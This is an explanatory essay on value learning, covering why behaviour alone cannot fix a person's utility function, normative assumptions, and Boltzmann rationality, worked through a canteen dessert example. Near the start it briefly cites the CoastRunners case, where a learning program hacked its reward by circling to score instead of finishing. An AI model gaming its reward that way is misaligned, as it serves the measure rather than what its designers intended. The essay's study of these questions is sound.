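# Normative assumptions in value learning: from observed human judgements to a utility function

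## What value learning infers, and what it has to assume

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want from data about them, chiefly their choices and statements, so that a machine can act on it. The result is usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for what the person prefers. Interest in the idea comes from AI safety research and from practical problems with goals that programmers write by hand. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a learning program never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the problem to recognising cats in a video. Writing a formal test for a cat is close to hopeless, but a program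 can learn to recognise one from examples, and perhaps a program could learn human goals in a similar way.

Daniel Dewey proposed an early formal version of the idea in 2011. According to the entry *value learning* on the online forum LessWrong, he suggested giving an agent a set of possible utility functions instead of one, with a probability for each that depends on the agent's history of interaction. The agent then acts on the expected value across the set. The proposal depends on the rule that turns human behaviour into evidence for one candidate function and against another. Soares raised the same problem for a machine that already has a detailed model of its operator, since it would still need explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that model.

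An office worker's canteen offers cake or fruit after lunch. Over ten working days, the worker takes cake seven times and fruit three times, but most evenings they say they wish they had taken fruit. Two sensible people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether cake or fruit has the higher utility for the worker.

### Rewards, policies and planners

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, expresses utility step by step. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a state (the worker stands at the counter on Tuesday) and an action (take the cake). A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term planner for the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into their policy. They write this as p(R) = π, where R is the reward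 function, p the planner and π the policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy form a planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann use deterministic policies and treat any apparent randomness as part of the state, but for the canteen it is easier to let the policy include probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of taking cake.

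Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Since nobody observes a planner, the researcher has to assume a human model, a rule for which judgements or actions to expect from a person with a given utility function. Daniel Filan made this point when interviewing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on the podcast AXRP (2020), saying that to learn what people are trying to do, "we need to figure out how they're trying to do it".

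### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees

The licence for putting wants into numbers comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. By continuity, if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. By independence, if B is at least as good as A, the order survives when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some further prize. For a finite set of outcomes and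 all the lotteries one can build from them, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ),

where pₖ is the chance that lottery L gives outcome Oₖ. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, so one may replace u by a·u + b, with a above zero, and nothing else.

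In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarter chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The three utilities could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. Because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, the numbers alone can't be used to compare one person's utility with another's.

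Real people violate the axioms. In a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. Now suppose those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people then prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. This switch violates the independence axiom, because both options changed in the same way, and no utility function fits both choices. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method that trains language models on people's preferences between their answers, presents the theorem as the theoretical justification for compressing preferences into a single function. Lambert also notes that practice strays far from the theory, since preferences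 drift and are influenced by how the choices are visually displayed.

A more basic difficulty in the office worker's case is that the theorem derives a utility function from preferences but provides no way to infer preferences from behaviour. Some economists equate the two, so that whatever a person chooses is what they prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a kind of judgement that explains choices. On that view, the worker may satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem still doesn't help us decide whether the lunchtime choice or the evening remark expresses the preference.

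### Why not copy the person

A machine could imitate people instead of inferring their utilities. This is enough for some jobs, but an imitator can do no better than the person it copies. Paul Christiano observes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A machine that copied the office worker would take cake on seven days out of ten, even though the worker complains about it in the evenings.

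To build a machine that improves on the person it learns from, designers need to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. In inverse reinforcement learning, that information comes from a model of the person's errors, which Christiano considers the central problem. Predictive accuracy, the usual measure in machine learning, does not help designers choose this model, because improving it means predicting both the person's good and bad decisions better.

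Armstrong and Mindermann also want a reward function because it carries over to new environments, people can interpret it, and it is usually much shorter than the policy it explains. If the canteen starts selling ice cream, a record of choices between cake and fruit is of little use, but a finding that the worker values sweetness highly and health somewhat more would still apply.

How much this matters depends on how ambitious the project is. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function should capture what humans care about, so that an AI system that maximises it more capably can make the world better for people than they could themselves. Shah offers this as a possible definition of what an AI system should do and sets aside whether it is feasible, so the definition can assume unlimited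 computing power and data. This includes the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. Shah doubts that ambitious value learning is the right aim. Christiano considers the same idealised case, with a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and calls the problem of extracting even a reasonable approximation of what that human wants "wide open".

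Narrow value learning aims only for behaviour that people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will extend to novel circumstances. *What is narrow value learning?* gives the example of an algorithm that learns what food someone likes. Imitation counts as narrow value learning, and so do methods that never represent a preference explicitly. Some of these can outperform their human supervisor, because people can often judge a performance that they could not give. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning has been narrow. Shah admits that the definitions of ambitious and narrow value learning are not quite of the same kind, since the first concerns what the best behaviour would be and the second concerns what a system actually does.

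Inferring values can be hard even in a narrow domain. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally, but probably not for designing a city. Choosing dessert is a far narrower task than designing a city, but it can raise the same difficulty. A caterer who only needs to know how much cake to bake can use the record of past choices. An assistant that orders dessert for the worker has to decide whether choosing cake seven times in ten reflects a preference it should satisfy or a habit it should correct.

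### How the answer depends on the assumption

The worker may prefer cake but choose a little carelessly. Cake then has the higher utility, the three days of fruit are mistakes, and the evening remarks are only what people commonly say about cake. Or the worker may prefer fruit but give in when the cake is in view. Fruit then has the higher utility, the seven days of cake are mistakes, and the remarks are sincere. The worker may instead want variety, in roughly the seven-to-three mix observed, in which case utilities should be assigned to whole weeks rather than to "cake" and "fruit". The worker may also want cake at noon and, by evening, want to have eaten fruit, without being mistaken at either time. Someone would then have to decide which preference counts, or how to combine the two.

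A longer record would not help. In a simple model, the chance that the worker chooses cake on a given day rises with the utility of cake, minus the utility of fruit, plus t, the pull that the sight of the cake exerts regardless of what the worker wants. The chance is 50 per cent when this total is zero and 70 per cent when it is some positive number d. If the total is d and t = 0, the utility of cake exceeds that of fruit by d. If the total is d and t = 2d, the utility of fruit exceeds that of cake by d. Ten thousand more days of observation would give a very precise estimate of d but would not show how much of it comes from utility and how much from pull.

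The evening remarks can't break the tie on their own either, because speaking is also behaviour and needs its own model. When a commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested learning from what people say about how they want their lives to go, Shah replied that this proposal contains a "mistake model" like any other. It treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go.

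### The part that data can test, and the part they cannot

A canteen manager could test some of this empirically by taking dessert orders at nine in the morning, when no cake is in sight. If t is zero, the worker should still choose cake about seven times in ten, as at the counter. If seeing the cake makes the worker choose it, the worker should order fruit more often. If the worker orders fruit on eight mornings out of ten, the model with a steady taste for cake and some noise has failed.

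Two readings of the worker's choices are harder to tell apart. On one, the worker wants fruit, and seeing the cake at the counter leads them to choose wrongly. On the other, the worker judges best at the counter, where they can see and smell the cake, and orders fruit in the morning by mistake because they have forgotten how good the cake is. Both readings predict fruit on eight mornings out of ten and cake at the counter on seven days out of ten. Both also predict the evening remarks, because by then the worker can no longer see the cake.

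An assumption that favours one planner-reward pair over another although both predict the same behaviour is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann chose the word "normative" because such assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They also show where the assumption enters the mathematics. To judge a reward function by the behaviour it would lead to, one needs the likelihood

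P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

a sum over all possible planners, and this is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. In the canteen, P(p) includes an opinion on whether people go wrong at the counter or at nine in the morning. Neither full knowledge of the policy nor a general preference for simple explanations can stand in for that opinion, as Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue.

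A human model predicts behaviour, which observers can test. It also includes assumptions for choosing between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and observation can't test those assumptions. One formula usually combines the two, but accurate predictions support only the predictive part. Laboratory work can hide this difference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes a person who steers a robotic arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, so the robot infers the wrong goal. In that setting, an experimenter can assign the goal beforehand and check whether a better human model recovers it. The same check isn't possible for an office worker at lunch, because nobody assigned the worker a goal.

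*The Specification Trap* (2025) connects the difficulty with David Hume's observation that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. More behavioural data therefore cannot supply the bridging premise, which has to come from elsewhere. The paper considers the objection that one may assume a normative framework and use the data only to estimate its parameters. It replies that the framework, including the idea that values form a utility function, is then itself a normative commitment. That is true, but it is a stronger objection to hiding the commitment than to making one. An assistant that orders the worker's dessert will act on some view of where the worker goes wrong, whether or not its designers have written that view down.

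The candidate assumptions are that people choose roughly what is best by their own standards, that they depart from it in known, systematic ways, that their pairwise comparisons reveal differences in score, that a measurable proxy such as clicks or ratings tracks utility, and that people's own verdicts on their mistakes are right. The first, approximate rationality, has been the usual choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that a person acts effectively to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning how to act well, as an office worker might be in their first two weeks.

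## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

A second office worker takes cake every day. Even if an observer knows that every choice this worker makes is the best one by the worker's own standards, the observer can't determine a unique reward function, and watching the same counter for longer won't help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to three causes. The worker may not care about anything, in which case taking cake every day is as rational as any other behaviour. The worker may care, but reward functions on different scales can represent the same wants. Or the worker may never have faced a choice that would distinguish two different wants, such as a love of sugar and a dislike of peeling oranges.

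### What stays hidden when the person is rational

Scale is the least troublesome of these. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. As with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 does not change which policies are optimal.

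Indifference is a stranger case because no experiment can rule it out. An agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way, so it could act exactly like someone who loves cake, however many canteens we observe it in. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to recover the reward function of any agent that has real preferences, but allow any output for an agent that has none. This is sensible, since people plainly want things. But we are still assuming that this particular worker wants something, because the worker's behaviour alone cannot establish it.

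An observer can settle the question of sugar or orange peel by experiment, for instance by offering peeled oranges. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. They prove that an observer who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward function, up to scale, with a small (logarithmic) number of experiments.

Reward shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. It pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and charges the agent for leaving it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action:

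R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The worker might gain five points on joining the queue and lose slightly more than five on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting makes it exactly cancel the gain. Over a whole sequence, all the added rewards cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The two functions therefore recommend the same behaviour, even though one seems to describe a person who enjoys queues and the other a person who doesn't.

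Behind this lies a difficulty in telling what a choice is worth now from what it leads to. The worker may take cake for the taste, or because the cake-eaters sit together by the window. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much stays open for an agent who gets a small bonus for randomness and so picks every option at least occasionally. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, then the reward functions that explain the policy are all those of the form

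f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′),

where λ is the weight on randomness, T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and v can be any function from states to numbers. Counting gives the size of the gap. With three states and two actions, a reward function has six entries. The policy supplies only one independent number per state, because the two probabilities must add up to one. Three numbers stay open, one for each state.

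Cao and colleagues prove that a person's rewards can be identified, up to an added constant, from behaviour driven by the same rewards under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For example, if the worker switches to fruit when the cake-eaters move to another table, the worker was choosing cake for the company. Their result covers rewards that depend only on state and action. If rewards may also depend on the next state, observing more environments cannot rule out reward shaping, but this ambiguity is harmless because shaping never changes which policy is best.

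Other ambiguities that behaviour leaves unresolved can do harm when someone uses a learned reward function in a new environment. Suppose the canteen sells a surprise dessert that is cake half the time and fruit half the time. A diner's choices depend only on the average reward of ordering it. One could therefore add 100 to the reward for a surprise that turns out to be cake, subtract 100 from the reward for one that turns out to be fruit, and change no choice. If the kitchen then starts serving cake nine times in ten, the altered function overvalues the surprise by 80 points. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for most kinds of behavioural data, when rewards may depend on the next state, the learned values of actions whose outcome probabilities have changed can be anything.

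*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this research together with an older literature in economics, and still lists identification among the foundational challenges of both. The methods are useful despite this problem. One application the survey describes learned route preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. However, both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Dropping that assumption creates an ambiguity that cannot be removed by observing people in a wider variety of environments.

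### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so nothing is left to predict. The observer must then split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, and any pair with p(R) = π counts as compatible.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that produces π from R. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that every planner capable of producing π produces it from some reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to produce the observed policy therefore rules out no reward functions and very few planners.

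Taking cake every day is therefore consistent with a deep aversion to sugar, if the worker's planner ignores the reward function and takes cake regardless. A more realistic planner, which pursues the worker's aims competently except when cake is in sight, would fit the same behaviour. Offering peeled oranges doesn't help, because the theorem covers complete policies, which already include what the worker would do with peeled oranges.

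*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes a machine simple enough to understand completely. The machine presses button 0 every turn until an outsider presses a button marked X. It then presses button 1 instead, and each further press of X switches it again. If the machine values pressing button 0, X works like coercive brain surgery. If it values pressing button 1, the first press of X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure, in which case it acts rationally throughout. Knowing the full algorithm gives us no reason to prefer any of these three interpretations.

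The cost of guessing wrong can be large. Performance regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which concerns agents that see only a distorted version of their true reward. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

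Suppose R is the reward function with the largest gap between the values of the best and worst policies, M and m. An assistant whose policy earns V under R has a regret of M − V. Under −R, every policy's value changes sign, so the best attainable value is −m, the assistant earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so one or both must be at least half that maximum.

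If a person's favoured dessert is worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that always orders cake loses nothing if the person prefers cake and 2 a day if they don't. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 a day on average, half the difference between the desserts, whichever one the person prefers. No rule can guarantee a smaller average loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also reports a loss of half the attainable value in a world of two states where only one gives reward and nobody knows which. The agent there can do no better than alternate between the two states.

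This is a worst case and implies nothing about the typical case. An assistant that is 95 per cent confident that cake is the worker's favourite, and orders it, expects to lose only 0.1 a day. But by the first theorem, the assistant can't derive that 95 per cent from behaviour alone.

### Three absurd explanations that are also simple

The usual remedy for results of this sort is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations, but simplicity does not rule out every unacceptable explanation. An aversion to sugar does look like a needlessly complicated explanation for eating cake every day. However, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that nobody would accept and that are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation.

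For the worker who always takes cake, the first pair combines an indifferent planner, which outputs "cake" whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything, so the worker wants nothing. The second pair has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the worker does and 0 to anything else, so the worker's only desire is to do what they do. The third pair negates both halves of the greedy pair. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever the worker does, so the worker detests every choice they make.

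| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Predicted choice | What an assistant maximising the reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Cake | Fruit |

The same three recipes work for a real person, whose policy is vastly more complicated than "cake". Any compatible pair, sensible or absurd, provides a way to compute the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair, in turn, consists of the policy and a few lines of code. The greedy pair, for example, needs a loop that looks for the highest reward and a test of whether an action matches the policy. Writing K for complexity and c₁ and c₂ for small constants,

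K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c₁ + c₂.

So the degenerate pairs sit within a few lines of the minimum, however complicated the person is.

Requiring only the reward function or only the planner to be simple does not help, because a reward of zero for everything is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others, and so divide the complexity in any proportion. They also consider measures of complexity that count a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair still counts as simple under these measures, because running it takes hardly longer than running the policy. For the two greedy pairs, they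 sketch a proof that works if the planner can read the reward function's source code.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function, (p, R), from its negative, (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so applying −p to −R gives p(R), the original policy. The negative pair predicts the same behaviour and takes only two more symbols to write, but its reward function is the opposite.

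Some negative pairs look quite ordinary, unlike the anti-rational worker. A simplified version of the first office worker always orders fruit at nine in the morning and always takes cake at the counter. Suppose the worker prefers fruit, and the planner picks the better dessert in the morning and the worse one at the counter. In the negative pair, the worker prefers cake, and the planner picks the worse dessert in the morning and the better one at the counter. These are the two readings the canteen manager could not tell apart: a weak-willed worker who prefers fruit and a forgetful one who prefers cake. Adding minus signs makes a program slightly longer, so a search for the shortest program would settle on the reading without them, but nobody can say which reading that is.

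### The step that remains a conjecture

So far, this shows only that absurd pairs lie close to the minimum complexity, not that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair. The razor misleads only if the sensible pair also lies well above the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but leave as a conjecture. A sensible pair, for them, is one that fits human judgements about what is rational. They note that formally defining those judgements would probably solve the whole problem.

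They offer three arguments. One is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about human error. Anchoring, for example, is the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's estimates. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to give the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy planners never err by their own reward functions and the anti-greedy planner errs at every step.

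Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary in ways that the observed behaviour does not determine. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same acts differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky examined the Allais paradox in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people report about their own values. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences and have not found one.

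The argument from detail is weaker than it looks. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the human policy is complex too, and what matters is how much more complex the pair is than the policy. If human brains contain something like a planner working on something like a reward function, the shortest program for human behaviour may well include both, and the sensible pair would be about as simple as any other. The argument from variation is better, because it suggests that a judgement about someone's errors contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the long record of failure suggestive, and it is no stronger than that.

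Much of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false. The sensible pair would then be about as long as the degenerate ones, to within a few lines of code, and about as long as its own negative. A program that chose between them by length would therefore be deciding what someone wants from a difference of a few symbols.

### Objections

The most obvious technical objection is that those few symbols depend on the programming language. Complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as negating a function or finding the largest of several numbers have short programs. The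 restriction is informal but seems fair, because anyone who builds the right answer into the language has made a normative assumption that few people will notice.

A broader objection is that the same argument applies to physics, yet physicists don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless. One can describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, and this description is only slightly longer than the shortest one. But physicists want to know what will happen, and what would happen in a different experiment, so two theories that agree on all of this serve them equally well. An assistant's designers need to separate what the worker wants from how the worker chooses, because the assistant will maximise what it takes the worker to want. Two ways of separating them can agree about every choice the worker would ever make and still lead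 the assistant to order different desserts.

Perhaps the most natural objection is that people work out what others want every day. They can tell a friend's wishes from lapses without much effort, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says that readers have tended to take the result either as irrelevant, like many theorems of its type, or as implying that nobody can know anything about anyone. He rejects both readings and asks how much a machine would need to be told.

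In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers tell the algorithm that a certain case of anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm can then learn from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which contain a great deal about what people want and how they go wrong. Without that initial information, these texts are only more behaviour to predict. The algorithm could predict that a person would write a given sentence about regret and still have no basis for treating the sentence as true, just as nobody takes a dishonest politician's speech at face value.

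In the pessimistic scenario, no clear boundary separates preferences from biases, so labelled examples cannot identify one. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste preference, and that the moral concern with purity relies on some of the same mechanisms as disgust. An algorithm might then learn a category that matches human judgement on the labelled cases but diverges from it on others. Greater intelligence would not correct this, just as it would not help an image classifier trained on wrong labels. Today's language models recognise textbook biases in ordinary prose, which supports the optimistic scenario for familiar cases. This is weaker evidence for cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the office worker's lunch may be one.

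### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns policies, so one might hope to get around it by examining how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this using the example of a poker player called Alice. She holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and both players show their cards.

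If Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob, she may want the money and expect to win, because she has worked out the odds. Or she may want Bob and expect to lose, because she has read his manner, and hope that his winning will put him in a good mood. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She would fold if she wanted the money and expected to lose, or if she wanted Bob and expected to win. An earlier essay, *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences*, goes through these combinations. An observer can therefore learn something from her action about her belief and desire together, but nothing about either one separately. Asking her may not help, since people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker and attraction.

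Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict its choices without knowing its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that always picks whichever of two treatments it expects to work better. They construct two models of the disease that fit all of the system's observed behaviour but favour different treatments once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure.

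A later essay in the same series, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, concedes that the uncertainty about Alice's wants doesn't really persist. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that for a human Alice one could usually tell by watching her in other circumstances, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. They add that anyone who draws this conclusion already relies on many normative assumptions about people. If Alice folds a hand she knows she would win, most observers will infer that she wants Bob to have the money, without seriously considering that she wants the money and reliably acts against getting it.

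The details of an algorithm can contain evidence about preferences that the resulting actions lack. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below a half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code will say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

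However, this reading depends on trusting that the variables in the code are accurately labelled as the chance of winning and Bob's behaviour. A brain has no such labels, so even with a complete wiring diagram, somebody has to decide which pattern of activity counts as an estimate and which as a wish. Neuroscience could make that decision much easier, for instance by showing that one process tracks the odds while another tracks Bob's face. But interpreting that evidence would still require a theory of what beliefs and desires are, which the evidence alone would not provide.

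### Why the model of mistakes matters most

Christiano made a similar point without the theorems. In what he calls "the easy goal inference problem", a machine has the complete table of a human's behaviour and must work out what that human wants. The problem is easy in the sense that he has removed every practical obstacle. Even so, he thinks it stays very hard even when the human makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. Progress in cognitive science might solve it, but he considers it much more likely that cognitive scientists would reply that the question wasn't well defined.

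The degenerate pairs show why he emphasises the model of mistakes so heavily. An assistant that adopts the greedy pair can explain the worker's behaviour perfectly, but maximising its reward function means copying what the worker would have done. The anti-greedy pair fits the behaviour equally well, yet an assistant that adopts it reverses every choice the worker makes. Neither planner distinguishes the worker's good choices from the bad ones, so neither pair helps an assistant order a better lunch than the worker would.

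Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match expert performance, and he asked what else would be needed. Finding out what the human brain is optimised for wouldn't reveal what people want, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to pursue for them. He suspects that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is no easier than describing human behaviour completely. The error models researchers used when he wrote were much simpler. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions.

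## Assuming that people are approximately rational

The standard model of a person who usually, but not always, picks the better option is Boltzmann rationality. It takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility:

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′)).

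Here c is one option, u(c) is its utility, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β (beta) measures how rational the person is. If β is zero, the person picks uniformly at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more often, and in the limit always picks it. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, so only differences in utility matter.

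### From ten lunches to a utility

An algorithm that uses this formula needs a list of the options and a record of what the person chose. For each candidate utility function, it computes the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with those utilities would make the recorded choices. It then favours the candidates with the highest likelihood.

The office worker who took cake on seven days out of ten had two options. If Δ is the utility of cake minus the utility of fruit, the formula reduces to

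P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δ)),

and the likelihood of the record is P(cake)⁷ · (1 − P(cake))³. This is highest when P(cake) is 0.7, which gives

β·Δ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The record determines only this product. If β is 1, cake's utility is higher by 0.85, and if β is 0.1, it is higher by 8.5. The size of β matters little as long as it stays constant for the worker, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. But the sign of β matters a great deal, because a β of −1 fits the record equally well and makes cake's utility lower by 0.85, so that the worker picks the worse dessert more often than the better one. Armstrong and Mindermann's negative pairs involve the same reversal. Researchers exclude it by assuming that β is positive.

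An algorithm can also start from a prior probability for each candidate and update it after every choice, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan do in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Suppose the worker prefers either cake by 0.85 or fruit by 0.85, with equal prior probability, and β is 1. The record is about 30 times more likely if the worker prefers cake, so the algorithm assigns that preference a probability of 97 per cent. If it also gives a β of −1 the same prior probability as a β of 1, the probability that the worker prefers cake stays at 50 per cent no matter how many lunches the algorithm observes.

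Strict optimality, the assumption that people always choose what is best, is a poor fit for the same ten days. If the worker's choices are always optimal, choosing cake on some days means cake is at least as good as fruit, and choosing fruit on others means fruit is at least as good as cake, so the two must be equal. One fruit day in a thousand would lead to the same conclusion. Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional mistakes, so the proportion of cake days can be evidence of how strongly the worker prefers cake.

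Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential shape from satisficing, which means settling for something good enough. The Boltzmann formula is the most random of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best option by a given amount on average. With β at 1, for example, the worker falls short by 0.25 a day, which is three tenths of 0.85. This is a good argument for the formula if the observer knows only how far the worker falls short on average. It is weaker if the observer knows from psychology that people's errors have patterns.

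### Errors, or tastes that nobody else can see

Economists arrived at the same formula while assuming that people make no errors at all. Their field is dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions, and Rawat and Rust show how closely it matches inverse reinforcement learning. Its formula for the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

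where Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ plays the role of 1/β. Daniel McFadden worked out the version for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences in 1987.

In the economists' account, the worker has passing tastes that an observer can't see, such as a craving for sugar on Monday or a sore tooth on Thursday. These add a random amount to the value of each dessert, and the worker always takes the dessert with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the worker's choices are indistinguishable from those of a Boltzmann-rational person who makes mistakes.

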